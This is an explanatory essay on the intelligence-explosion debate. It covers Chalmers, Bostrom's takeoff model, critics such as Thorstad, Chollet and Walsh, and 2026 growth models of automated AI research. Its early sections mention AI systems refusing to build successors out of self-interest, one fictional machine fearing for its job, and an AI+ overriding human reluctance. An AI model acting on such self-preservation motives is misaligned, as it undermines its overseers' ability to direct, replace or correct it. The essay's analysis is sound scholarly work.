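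Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature end because they run out of some resource, though he expects energy to last for many generations of AI+. Other defeaters are motivational. People might decide against building such systems, or governments might ban them. The machines might also refuse to create successors, either because people designed them to refuse or because they saw that doing so was against their interests. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen.

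Good knew a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. This addresses the fear of being replaced, but it works less well for a machine that worries about what its improved self would want.

In *Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. When Chalmers discussed the subject with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. This fear is a good reason to doubt that one country would stop alone. Vinge also claimed that progress would continue even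 if every government were in deadly fear of the result, but that is a guess about politics that competition alone doesn't establish.

A single AI+ that badly wanted to create successors might be enough to overcome everyone else's reluctance. Chalmers grants this if it is the first AI+ built, but if others come before it, they may be able to control it.

### Why they expect it to be quick

Vinge used a comparison with evolution to argue that progress would be fast. Animals adapt to new problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can imagine what would happen and discard the bad ideas, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran the same kind of mental trials much faster would have a similar advantage over people.

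Bostrom gives physical reasons for thinking that machines could do this. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and optical signals between computer chips travel at the speed of light. The brain does a huge number of things at once, so these figures don't mean that a machine would think ten million times as fast as a person. In 1965, Good expected computers to switch about a million times as fast as the brain, but thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" as well.

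The ability to copy an AI may matter more than its speed. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human researcher, and most of what they know has to be taught again to the next one. A copy of a program starts with everything the original knows and can begin work at once. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of an AI that share what they have learned with each other every hour. The copies could also have the same goal, which would spare them much of the friction that slows human organisations. So as soon as a laboratory had built a better AI researcher, it could put many copies to work on the next one.

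More copies of an AI are not always a good substitute for a better mind. Copies help most with work that divides into separate parts, and extra speed helps most when steps must be done in order. Bostrom suggests that neither may be enough to produce something like Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, which an office building full of mediocre writers might never equal. If the next advance in AI needs an idea that is similarly hard to produce, a million competent copies could fail to find it.

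### When each generation takes half as long

Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, in which the machines only get faster. Either could happen without the other, but the most dramatic version of the argument combines them. He credits the speed argument to Solomonoff and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996.

Suppose human-level AIs are designing computer chips, and that it takes them two years of work to design a chip twice as fast. They then run on the new chip. The next design takes just as much work, but they think twice as fast, so they finish it in one year. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total time in years is

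2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

Each term covers half of the remaining distance to 4, so the sum never passes it, however many terms there are. Chalmers adds that each generation might also be 10% more intelligent, which gives these figures:

| Generations completed | Years passed | Speed (start = 1) | Intelligence (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 8 | 1.33 |
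| 5 | 3.875 | 32 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 1,024 | 2.59 |

Both columns become infinite at four years. After ten generations the machines are a thousand times as fast but less than three times as intelligent. To become a hundred times as intelligent they would need 49 generations, and the last of those would have to design its successor in about a fifth of a microsecond, during which light travels less than 70 metres. The arithmetic stops describing anything that could exist long before then. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out the infinity, but he thinks human brains are probably not near the physical limits, so both speed and intelligence might still go far beyond ours.

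The example assumes that doubling the speed always takes two years of thought, however advanced the chips already are. If each design needed twice as much thought as the last, the extra thought would cancel out the extra speed, and every generation would take two years. If each needed three times as much, the generations would take 2, 3 and then 4.5 years, so progress would slow down even though the designers kept getting faster.

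It also assumes that thinking is the only thing that takes time. Suppose each generation needs another six months to manufacture and install the chips, and no amount of thinking shortens this. Ten generations would then take nine years instead of four, and the later ones would arrive about every six months. Nothing would ever become infinite. But computers would still double in speed about twice a year, which is several times faster than under Moore's law, so change could still become too fast for people to direct.

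### Effort and difficulty

Bostrom put the whole question of speed into one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence requires. Nobody has a unit for either, so the equation can't be used to predict a date. It does show that a takeoff can be fast either because improvement is easy or because, though improvement is hard, the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

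Bostrom defines takeoff as starting when a machine is as capable as an individual person and ending when it is vastly more capable than all of humanity combined. He calls it fast if this takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. During takeoff, the system may reach what he calls the crossover, after which most of the effort to improve it comes from the system itself. Before the crossover, a better system helps only a little with building the next one.

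*Superintelligence 6*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from the crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too weak to notice. It would become strong only if Google's products did most of its employees' work.

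After the crossover, any gain in the system's ability adds in proportion to the effort that goes into improving it. If recalcitrance stays constant, the result is exponential growth. Bostrom also works through a more extreme case, in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Let I be the system's intelligence and c the effort that people contribute, which stays constant. At first the system contributes almost nothing, and

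dI/dt = c·I

Bostrom chooses c so that the system doubles in ability every 18 months. At the crossover the system's own effort equals that of the people, and the equation becomes

dI/dt = (c + I)·I

After the crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18. At 17.9 months the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, and at 18 months, the time one more doubling would have taken at the old pace, the solution becomes infinite.

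His model has recalcitrance falling because he assumed that roughly constant human effort had produced the steady doubling. If human effort was growing during that time, recalcitrance could have fallen more slowly or not at all, and the model would no longer produce an infinity. He presented the model only as an illustration.

He gives several more specific reasons to expect a fast or moderate takeoff. One missing insight might hold AI back for years, and a system might jump from below human level to far above it once someone finds that insight. People may also notice progress late because they place a village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, though the two are close together compared with a mouse. A new AI that could read with understanding might master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. Its owners could buy more computers to run more copies, and enough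 hardware might already be available to run a vast number of them. The effort to improve the AI would also grow, first because a promising machine attracts money and researchers, and later because the machine does the work itself.

Two of these reasons, unread data and unused hardware, now look weak. One participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level, and why its makers would not already have been using all the hardware that helped. Developers did train language models on much of the internet when the models were still far below human level, and they train the leading ones on some of the largest computer systems ever built. AI can still gain from more data and hardware, but a newly human-level system is unlikely to find a large unused supply of either. A very fast takeoff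 would therefore have to come mainly from better algorithms and from the machines' growing contribution to AI development.

One doubt raised in the same discussion was that many projects attract more money and researchers when they look promising, but none has ever come to contribute more to its own improvement than the rest of the world does. Bostrom acknowledged that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent "outside myth and religion", since the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions took at least decades, and he did not rule out a slow takeoff. Unlike earlier projects, an AI that can do research produces the same kind of work that went into making it, so it is at least easier to imagine the AI doing most of the work of improving itself.

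Even then, *Superintelligence 6* points out, recalcitrance must not grow much between the crossover and superintelligence. This condition is close to the proportionality thesis, and Bostrom says less about it than about what happens near human level. He expected that simulated brains might become easier to improve at first, then harder again once programmers had fixed the most obvious inefficiencies.

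## What do critics say is wrong with the argument?

A critic can reject the argument for a singularity without thinking that superintelligence is impossible. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence. He also grants that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea, which other critics dispute. He doubts that intelligence would then grow as fast, and for as long, as a singularity requires.

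### The growth claim

Thorstad disputes the claim that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours and the machines control our future. Exponential growth is often too slow for this. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, as it does in Bostrom's 18-month model. That growth also has to last. World population grew hyperbolically for a while, and von Foerster's forecast failed because that growth stopped.

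Some advocates claim less. Chalmers allowed decades for each of his steps, so a thousandfold gain in twenty years would be fast enough to fit his prediction. An objection that refutes Bostrom's prediction may therefore not refute Chalmers's slower one.

### Five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low probability before anyone looks at the evidence for it, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough to make it credible. This is sound if the starting probability really is low. He thinks it is low because such growth rates are so unusual, but no machine has ever been able to do all its own research, so the past is a weaker guide here than usual. He also writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", which is a stronger claim than his reasons support. By his own account, they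 leave an explosion physically possible and put the burden of proof on the people who predict one.

His second reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easy fish first. Drug companies, for example, got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI might be better than people at finding ideas, but the easy ones would still be gone.

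Thorstad is probably right that good ideas get harder to find, and he acknowledges that many advocates already include this in their models. But this doesn't necessarily mean progress will slow down, because in an intelligence explosion each advance also adds to the workforce looking for the next one. As with the machines that design their own chips, progress slows down only if the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

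The third reason is bottlenecks. Suppose machines do nine-tenths of the work in AI research instantly, but the last tenth takes as long as before. Research is then ten times as fast, and further gains in intelligence can't make it any faster. Thorstad expects some steps to be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building chip factories and generating energy. He first concludes that a remaining bottleneck would slow self-improvement, and later that a single one would be enough to "halt an intelligence explosion". The arithmetic supports only the first conclusion, because research at ten times the speed would fit ten years of progress into one, which most people would call an explosion.

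Fourth, growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, so engineers can't keep shrinking them for long. Such limits guarantee that growth will end, but not that it will end before superintelligence. Chalmers, replying in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his argument, pointed out that machines might go far beyond us even if nobody could find much better algorithms. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He also admitted that he had no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible.

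The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. He adds that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent.

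This is a good objection to anyone who predicts superintelligence from hardware trends alone, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about intelligence in general. First, whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of winning. Second, the survey relates performance to computing power, while the explosion most forecasters now discuss would come mainly from better algorithms. Still, Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence should say what that means and why it would make a machine correspondingly better at designing other machines.

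### What is left of Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences?

Thorstad criticizes the proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers wrote that his argument might depend largely on this thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on it. He had supported it mainly by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, and that one observation can't show whether later gains would also be proportionate.

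He also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what Turing did. Restating the example in terms of design ability alone doesn't fix it, because Turing's machines may have had no ability to design anything, and the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person may have been enormous. These objections succeed, so although the proportionality thesis might still be true, the Turing example gives almost no reason to believe it.

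Thorstad also responds to Bostrom's other reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepts that simplifying a simulated brain, giving a machine more to read and adding hardware are plausible ways to improve it, but says Bostrom never shows that the gains would be large enough or last long enough. People have had the Library of Congress for a long time, for example, and it has improved their abilities only to a limited extent. Bostrom also suggests that one clever insight might be enough, or that a machine might improve rapidly once it relies mostly on general reasoning. Thorstad thinks these suggestions merely restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

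Thorstad's last objection is to the equation that produces Bostrom's 18 months. Bostrom assumed that roughly constant human effort had kept computers doubling in power, but Thorstad points out that a doubling in 2014 took about eighteen times as much research as one in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance, the effort needed for a given gain, has been rising, and that Bostrom's model would therefore not produce even exponential growth.

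Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. Recalcitrance in Bostrom's equation is the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the effort grew eighteenfold. The effort per extra transistor therefore fell enormously, and if a machine's own effort grew in step with its hardware, the equation would still give hyperbolic growth. Thorstad gets a different answer only by adding his fifth reason, that intelligence lags far behind hardware, so most of his case against Bostrom's model depends on that claim.

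### Defending a weaker hypothesis

In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, who models AI progress at Forethought, answer the critics by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments behind it and avoids much of the criticism. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about progress in machine learning and a new mathematical model. Their argument about the weak version is persuasive, because change could become too fast for people to direct long before intelligence had grown a thousandfold. But it doesn't support Bostrom's figure of 18 months.

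By default, their model assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that running two copies of an AI is not like hiring two researchers, because the copies are identical while each new person brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary engineer called Ava could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring draws on a limited pool of talent, so its later recruits are worse on average. The reader accepted this for the first few copies but expected the returns to fall after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and become a "groupthink factory". A developer could train several different models for more variety, but nobody knows how much that would help.

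Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) supports part of Thorstad's scepticism. It shows mathematically that growth towards infinity on a definite date is harder to achieve than recent models suggest, because each cycle of the feedback loop would have to get shorter, with its length shrinking rapidly towards zero. It also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. AI progress could therefore accelerate dramatically even if hyperbolic growth is as unlikely as Thorstad thinks.

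### Does intelligence belong to a single mind?

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He thought people who predict an explosion imagine intelligence as a "brain in jar" that can grow regardless of its surroundings. Human ability, he argued, depends mostly on language, books, tools and other people, and a clever person raised in the jungle is only a "hairless ape". In his view, it takes a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI, and that AI could no more build its own superior than any one person could. Yudkowsky quoted much of the essay in a point-by-point answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

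Chalmers had already answered critics who thought a machine would lack a body or a culture. If intelligence requires these, he argued, engineers can give the AI a robot body and other intelligent systems to live among. MIRI adds in its reply that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet people became much more capable. Its best example is AlphaGo Zero. Human knowledge of Go had built up over generations of players, and no individual could have reinvented it and then beaten the champions. AlphaGo Zero did so in three days by playing against itself. One machine can therefore overtake what a culture has accumulated, at least where it can practice quickly. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and many experiments in AI research are slow and expensive.

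Chollet also argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this trivial, and using it to set limits on AI "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

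(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After four heads and no tails, for instance, the rule gives tails a probability of one in six. Over many flips, its estimates approach the true bias of any coin, and if the coin is fair, its predictions are only slightly worse than if it had assumed fairness from the start. The rule is useful only if the past is some guide to the future, as it is in our world. Some methods work on far more problems in our world than others do, and a method can be called "general" in that sense. Chollet's claim that AI systems were "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks" is also outdated, since developers now use the same language models to write software, answer legal questions and do mathematics.

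François Chollet's point about bottlenecks has held up better. He observed that science, investment and military empires all build on their own success, but their growth doesn't explode because some other part of the system always limits it. He went too far when he wrote that such systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", since the world economy has grown exponentially. But Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had advanced at a steady pace, and blamed human bureaucracy. He also guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast, but had no extra computers for experiments, might speed up progress only fiftyfold, which would still be an explosion despite the severe bottleneck.

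Chollet doesn't seem to have changed his mind about the conclusion. In a later interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he agreed that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that self-improving systems are real, but said they don't typically explode because improving one part makes another the bottleneck. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026) describes his attempt to build human-level AI from first principles. That is consistent with the 2017 essay, which already expected civilisation to produce machines more intelligent than any one person.

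### An explosion without a single mind

The idea that intelligence is social can also be a reason to expect an explosion. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, reject the idea that it would come from one enormous mind improving itself. All three work with a research team at Google. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, such as larger primate groups, language, and later writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts didn't understand their role in the economy, but the whole system was in effect more intelligent than the scribe. The three researchers expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city". An agent with a hard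 problem could copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results.

They support this with experiments on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced internal debates between different points of view, although nobody had trained them to. The researchers then strengthened these debates and concluded that they are partly responsible for the models' accuracy on hard problems. But each debate took place inside a single model. If training one model is enough to produce a useful "society of thought", a company might get many of the benefits of a society without involving outsiders.

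Evans and colleagues rule out less than they seem to. They give no reason why a society of agents should improve slowly, and Bostrom's argument already relied on huge numbers of copies working together. MIRI's earlier reply to Chollet argued that a hundred agents pursuing one goal have much the same practical effect as a single agent. For example, OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem took as many as 10,000 agents, according to Klainerman, but one company ran them all.

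The social view has a bigger effect on what people should do. If Evans and colleagues are right, governments that try to prevent a single all-powerful mind may be guarding against something that will never exist. Evans and colleagues instead recommend building institutions for agents, with defined roles like those of judge and jury, and AI systems that check each other. They also write that the intelligence explosion is "already here", which is true only if an explosion means any large gain in collective intelligence. By that standard, the invention of writing was also an intelligence explosion, and its effects took thousands of years to unfold.

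### Is a better thinker a better designer?

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but no runaway growth, because people might have to do much of the painful work of programming that AI themselves. He thought one of his best arguments was that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but no speech recogniser had ever improved deep learning. Similarly, most people can learn a new skill much more easily than they can learn how to learn.

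Chalmers retells a related objection from a teacher in one of his audiences, who parodied Good's argument. A "superteacher", better than any existing teacher, could teach even better teachers, so there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this to happen, and one likely reason is that a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, whereas an AI designer can change the machine itself. Still, the parody shows that Good's reasoning doesn't hold for every skill that people can use to pass on that same skill.

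Walsh's factual premise is now out of date. Klainerman, though a sceptic, describes two systems that improve the technology they run on. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly rewrites its own programming software and tests the results, and some of the changes make it better at making later changes. AlphaEvolve proposes and tests new algorithms, including some used to train the language model inside it. Engineers also hand over more of their ordinary work to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that can write entire files of code. These examples show that AI can help improve AI, but not that each improvement is large enough to produce the next.

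Klainerman compares the problem to making life from simple chemicals. Chemists can make many of the components of a cell, but after seventy years they still can't get them to sustain each other. He thinks AI researchers are in the same position, with many separate improvements but no process that keeps going by itself. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because AI research could speed up a great deal with people still doing some of the steps, whereas a cell that needs a chemist at every step isn't alive. Klainerman's other objection is harder to answer. Today's systems improve towards a goal that someone has set, and he asks what goal could have led a machine to discover calculus or quantum mechanics. If superintelligence needs an idea of that kind, solving famous problems doesn't show that machines can supply it. But machines may not need to supply such an idea if superintelligence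 mostly requires larger models and many small improvements.

Walsh also doubted that human intelligence is a special point beyond which growth runs away. Most recent forecasts don't depend on this, because they start from skill at AI research. He also suggested that intelligence may have undiscovered limits not far above the human level, much as primates seem to have a limit on the size of their social groups. The mathematical results of 2026 are evidence against a limit at the human level, at least in mathematics, though they can't show how much higher it is. Walsh also pointed out that some problems are too hard for any computer, however fast. Chalmers had answered a similar argument by noting that mice, apes and Einstein may all be subject to the same limits of computation, yet they differ greatly in intelligence. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) went through all six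 of Walsh's arguments and came to similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

None of the recent results refutes the bottleneck objection. *Lossy self-improvement*, from the newsletter Interconnects, updates it for current AI. It accepts that AI models will become central to building new models, and expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. But it predicts that friction will use up much of the gain from each round of self-improvement, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. In that case, AI could do more and more of the research while the pace of progress hardly changed.

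## Would automated AI research keep accelerating?

If AI took over all of AI research, progress would probably jump at first, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of when that would happen. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible, though they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

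### A loop without new chips

AI can help to improve its own software or the chips it runs on. Software here means everything except the chips, including training methods, data and the code that runs the finished models. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software, partly because AI is improving quickly at that work and partly because better software can speed up further research without waiting for factories to make new chips. If an AI finds a way to run on half the computing power, its developer can run twice as many copies almost immediately. In a purely software-driven explosion, the stock of chips stays about the same and all the acceleration comes from using it better.

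The automated workforce would be far larger than today's human one from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the daily total is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, but even the low end far exceeds the thousands of researchers the leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. It also assumes that the company would use all its capacity for running models on research, though some of that capacity now serves paying customers.

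If the workforce stayed at 20 million, progress would speed up only once, then slow down again as the easy ideas ran out.

### The growth model

Chan and colleagues borrow their model from the economics of innovation. Let S be the quality of AI software, starting at 1 on the day AI takes over all the research, and let E be the amount of research labour. Then:

dS/dt = c·S^(1 − β)·E^λ

The constant c only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research labour. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so the rate doubles if λ is 1. If researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With the same number of researchers, each doubling of S divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

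Before automation, E depends on how many people companies hire. Afterwards the researchers are themselves software. On a fixed stock of chips, software that runs twice as efficiently supports twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to S. Putting this into the equation, and collecting the constants into one number g, gives:

dS/dt = g·S^(1 + k), where k = λ − β

Here g is the growth rate at the start. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β because the remaining ideas are harder. The overall effect is to multiply it by 2^k. Dividing both sides by S^(1 + k) and integrating from S = 1 gives:

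(1 − S^(−k))/k = gt

S = (1 − kgt)^(−1/k)

If k is positive, the bracket in the last line shrinks to zero at t = 1/(kg), and S becomes infinite. If k is zero, the solution is S = e^(gt), which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is negative, software keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls forever.

Researchers usually state the condition in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. As long as ideas get harder to find, r is above 1 exactly when k is positive. So r determines whether progress accelerates, and k and g determine how quickly.

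Suppose that β = 1 and that software quality is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, so g = ln 3, or about 1.1. In the table, "pace" means the percentage growth rate.

| r | Software quality after one year | Time until the pace is ten times the start | Software quality by then | Infinite point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 | never | – | never |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | never | – | never |
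| 1.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 years | 100,000 | 4.6 years |
| 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.6 years | 100 | 1.8 years |
| 1.9 | 146 | 0.9 years | 13 | 1.0 years |

The results are very sensitive to r. At 1.2, growth in the first year is almost the same as steady growth, while at 1.9 nearly the whole explosion happens in that year. The starting pace also matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of threefold, 3.5-fold and tenfold software progress per year. Starting from tenfold progress would more than halve every waiting time in the table.

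No real process reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because physical and computational limits restrict what software can do on a given chip. Some parts of the software are already close to their limits. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that uses half of what a chip can do can be made at most twice as fast. Other methods have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

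Nobody knows how much software can improve on the same chips, and that limit matters more than the date of the infinite point. If software could improve only tenfold, none of the cases in the table would ever reach ten times the starting pace. If r is 1.2, software would have to become 100,000 times better to reach that pace, so an r only slightly above 1 might never produce much of an explosion.

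### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r from history. When software improves at a steady rate, growth in research labour must exactly offset the growing difficulty of the research. This means λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research labour. Cunningham and colleagues count both people and computing power for experiments as research effort. They find that effort and software quality have both roughly tripled each year, which puts r at 1, on the border.

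The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. As Chan and colleagues report, they found that computer hardware, farming and drug development have all needed more and more research to keep progressing at the same rate. This shows that β is above zero, but an explosion is still possible if λ is larger. For chips, r seems to have been well above 1. The growth figures for 1971 to 2014, about three-million-fold for transistors and eighteenfold for research effort, give

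r = ln(3,000,000)/ln(18) ≈ 5

That effort includes spending on equipment, so the figure for labour alone would be lower. Chips still didn't cause an explosion, because better chips did not increase the number of chip researchers. If AI research were fully automated, better AI would add to the research workforce.

The main estimates for AI come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Their central estimates for three areas of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, so the first two include values below 1. Forethought's earlier analysis, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

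Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and k = 0.39. They start with software that doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76%, as long as the one before. The pace reaches ten times the start after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

So after about a year and a half, AI would make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks.

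The λ of 1.40 looks too high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in each other's way. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, every wait in the model becomes 1.4 times as long, and the tenfold pace arrives after about two years. The table above also uses a λ above 1, since r is above 1 and β is 1. Setting λ to 1 moves its infinite points to 5.5, 2.7 and 1.9 years. These times are still short, so correcting λ matters less than the doubt about r.

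The true r could be lower than the estimates because companies were buying far more computing power throughout the period the data cover. Some of the apparent gains from better software may have been possible only because of that extra power. The true r could also be higher, since most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, which could bias the result in either direction.

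Researchers have also measured a different quantity from the one the model needs. Their estimates use training efficiency, which is how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level. But the number of AI researchers depends on how little compute the finished model needs to run. More efficient training lets the developer train a more capable model, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. It might be a great many, if one brilliant researcher can do what a crowd of mediocre ones can't. For this reason, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the process in such models a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He suggests treating it as a lower bound because a developer could also use the AI workforce to make AI more intelligent.

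### Would they run out of computing power for experiments?

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models. If a company suddenly had 20 million automated researchers but the same number of chips, each would have very little computing power for experiments. Whether research would keep accelerating depends on how far they could make up for running fewer experiments each by thinking better, for example by choosing experiments more carefully.

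Economists describe this with a formula. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the research labour, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important:

research effort = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ (rho) is negative, labour cannot fully replace computing power. However large L becomes, effort never exceeds (½)^(1/ρ) while K stays at 1. With ρ at −0.2, that limit is 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a corresponding speed-up of about 30 times from an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. If that lasted, a year of progress would take about 12 days. With ρ at −1, the limit is only 2. A bottleneck in experiments could therefore be almost irrelevant or close to decisive, depending on the value of ρ, which Epoch said it had no good estimate of.

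Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, to estimate how strongly the companies responded by using more of it per employee. This gives the elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, labour can replace computing power well enough for an explosion, provided r is also above 1. If it is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers would then cause an explosion.

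Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58, which suggests that labour can easily replace computing power. But the largest models grew so quickly that near-full-scale experiments became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Better algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-scale training runs by the same proportion.

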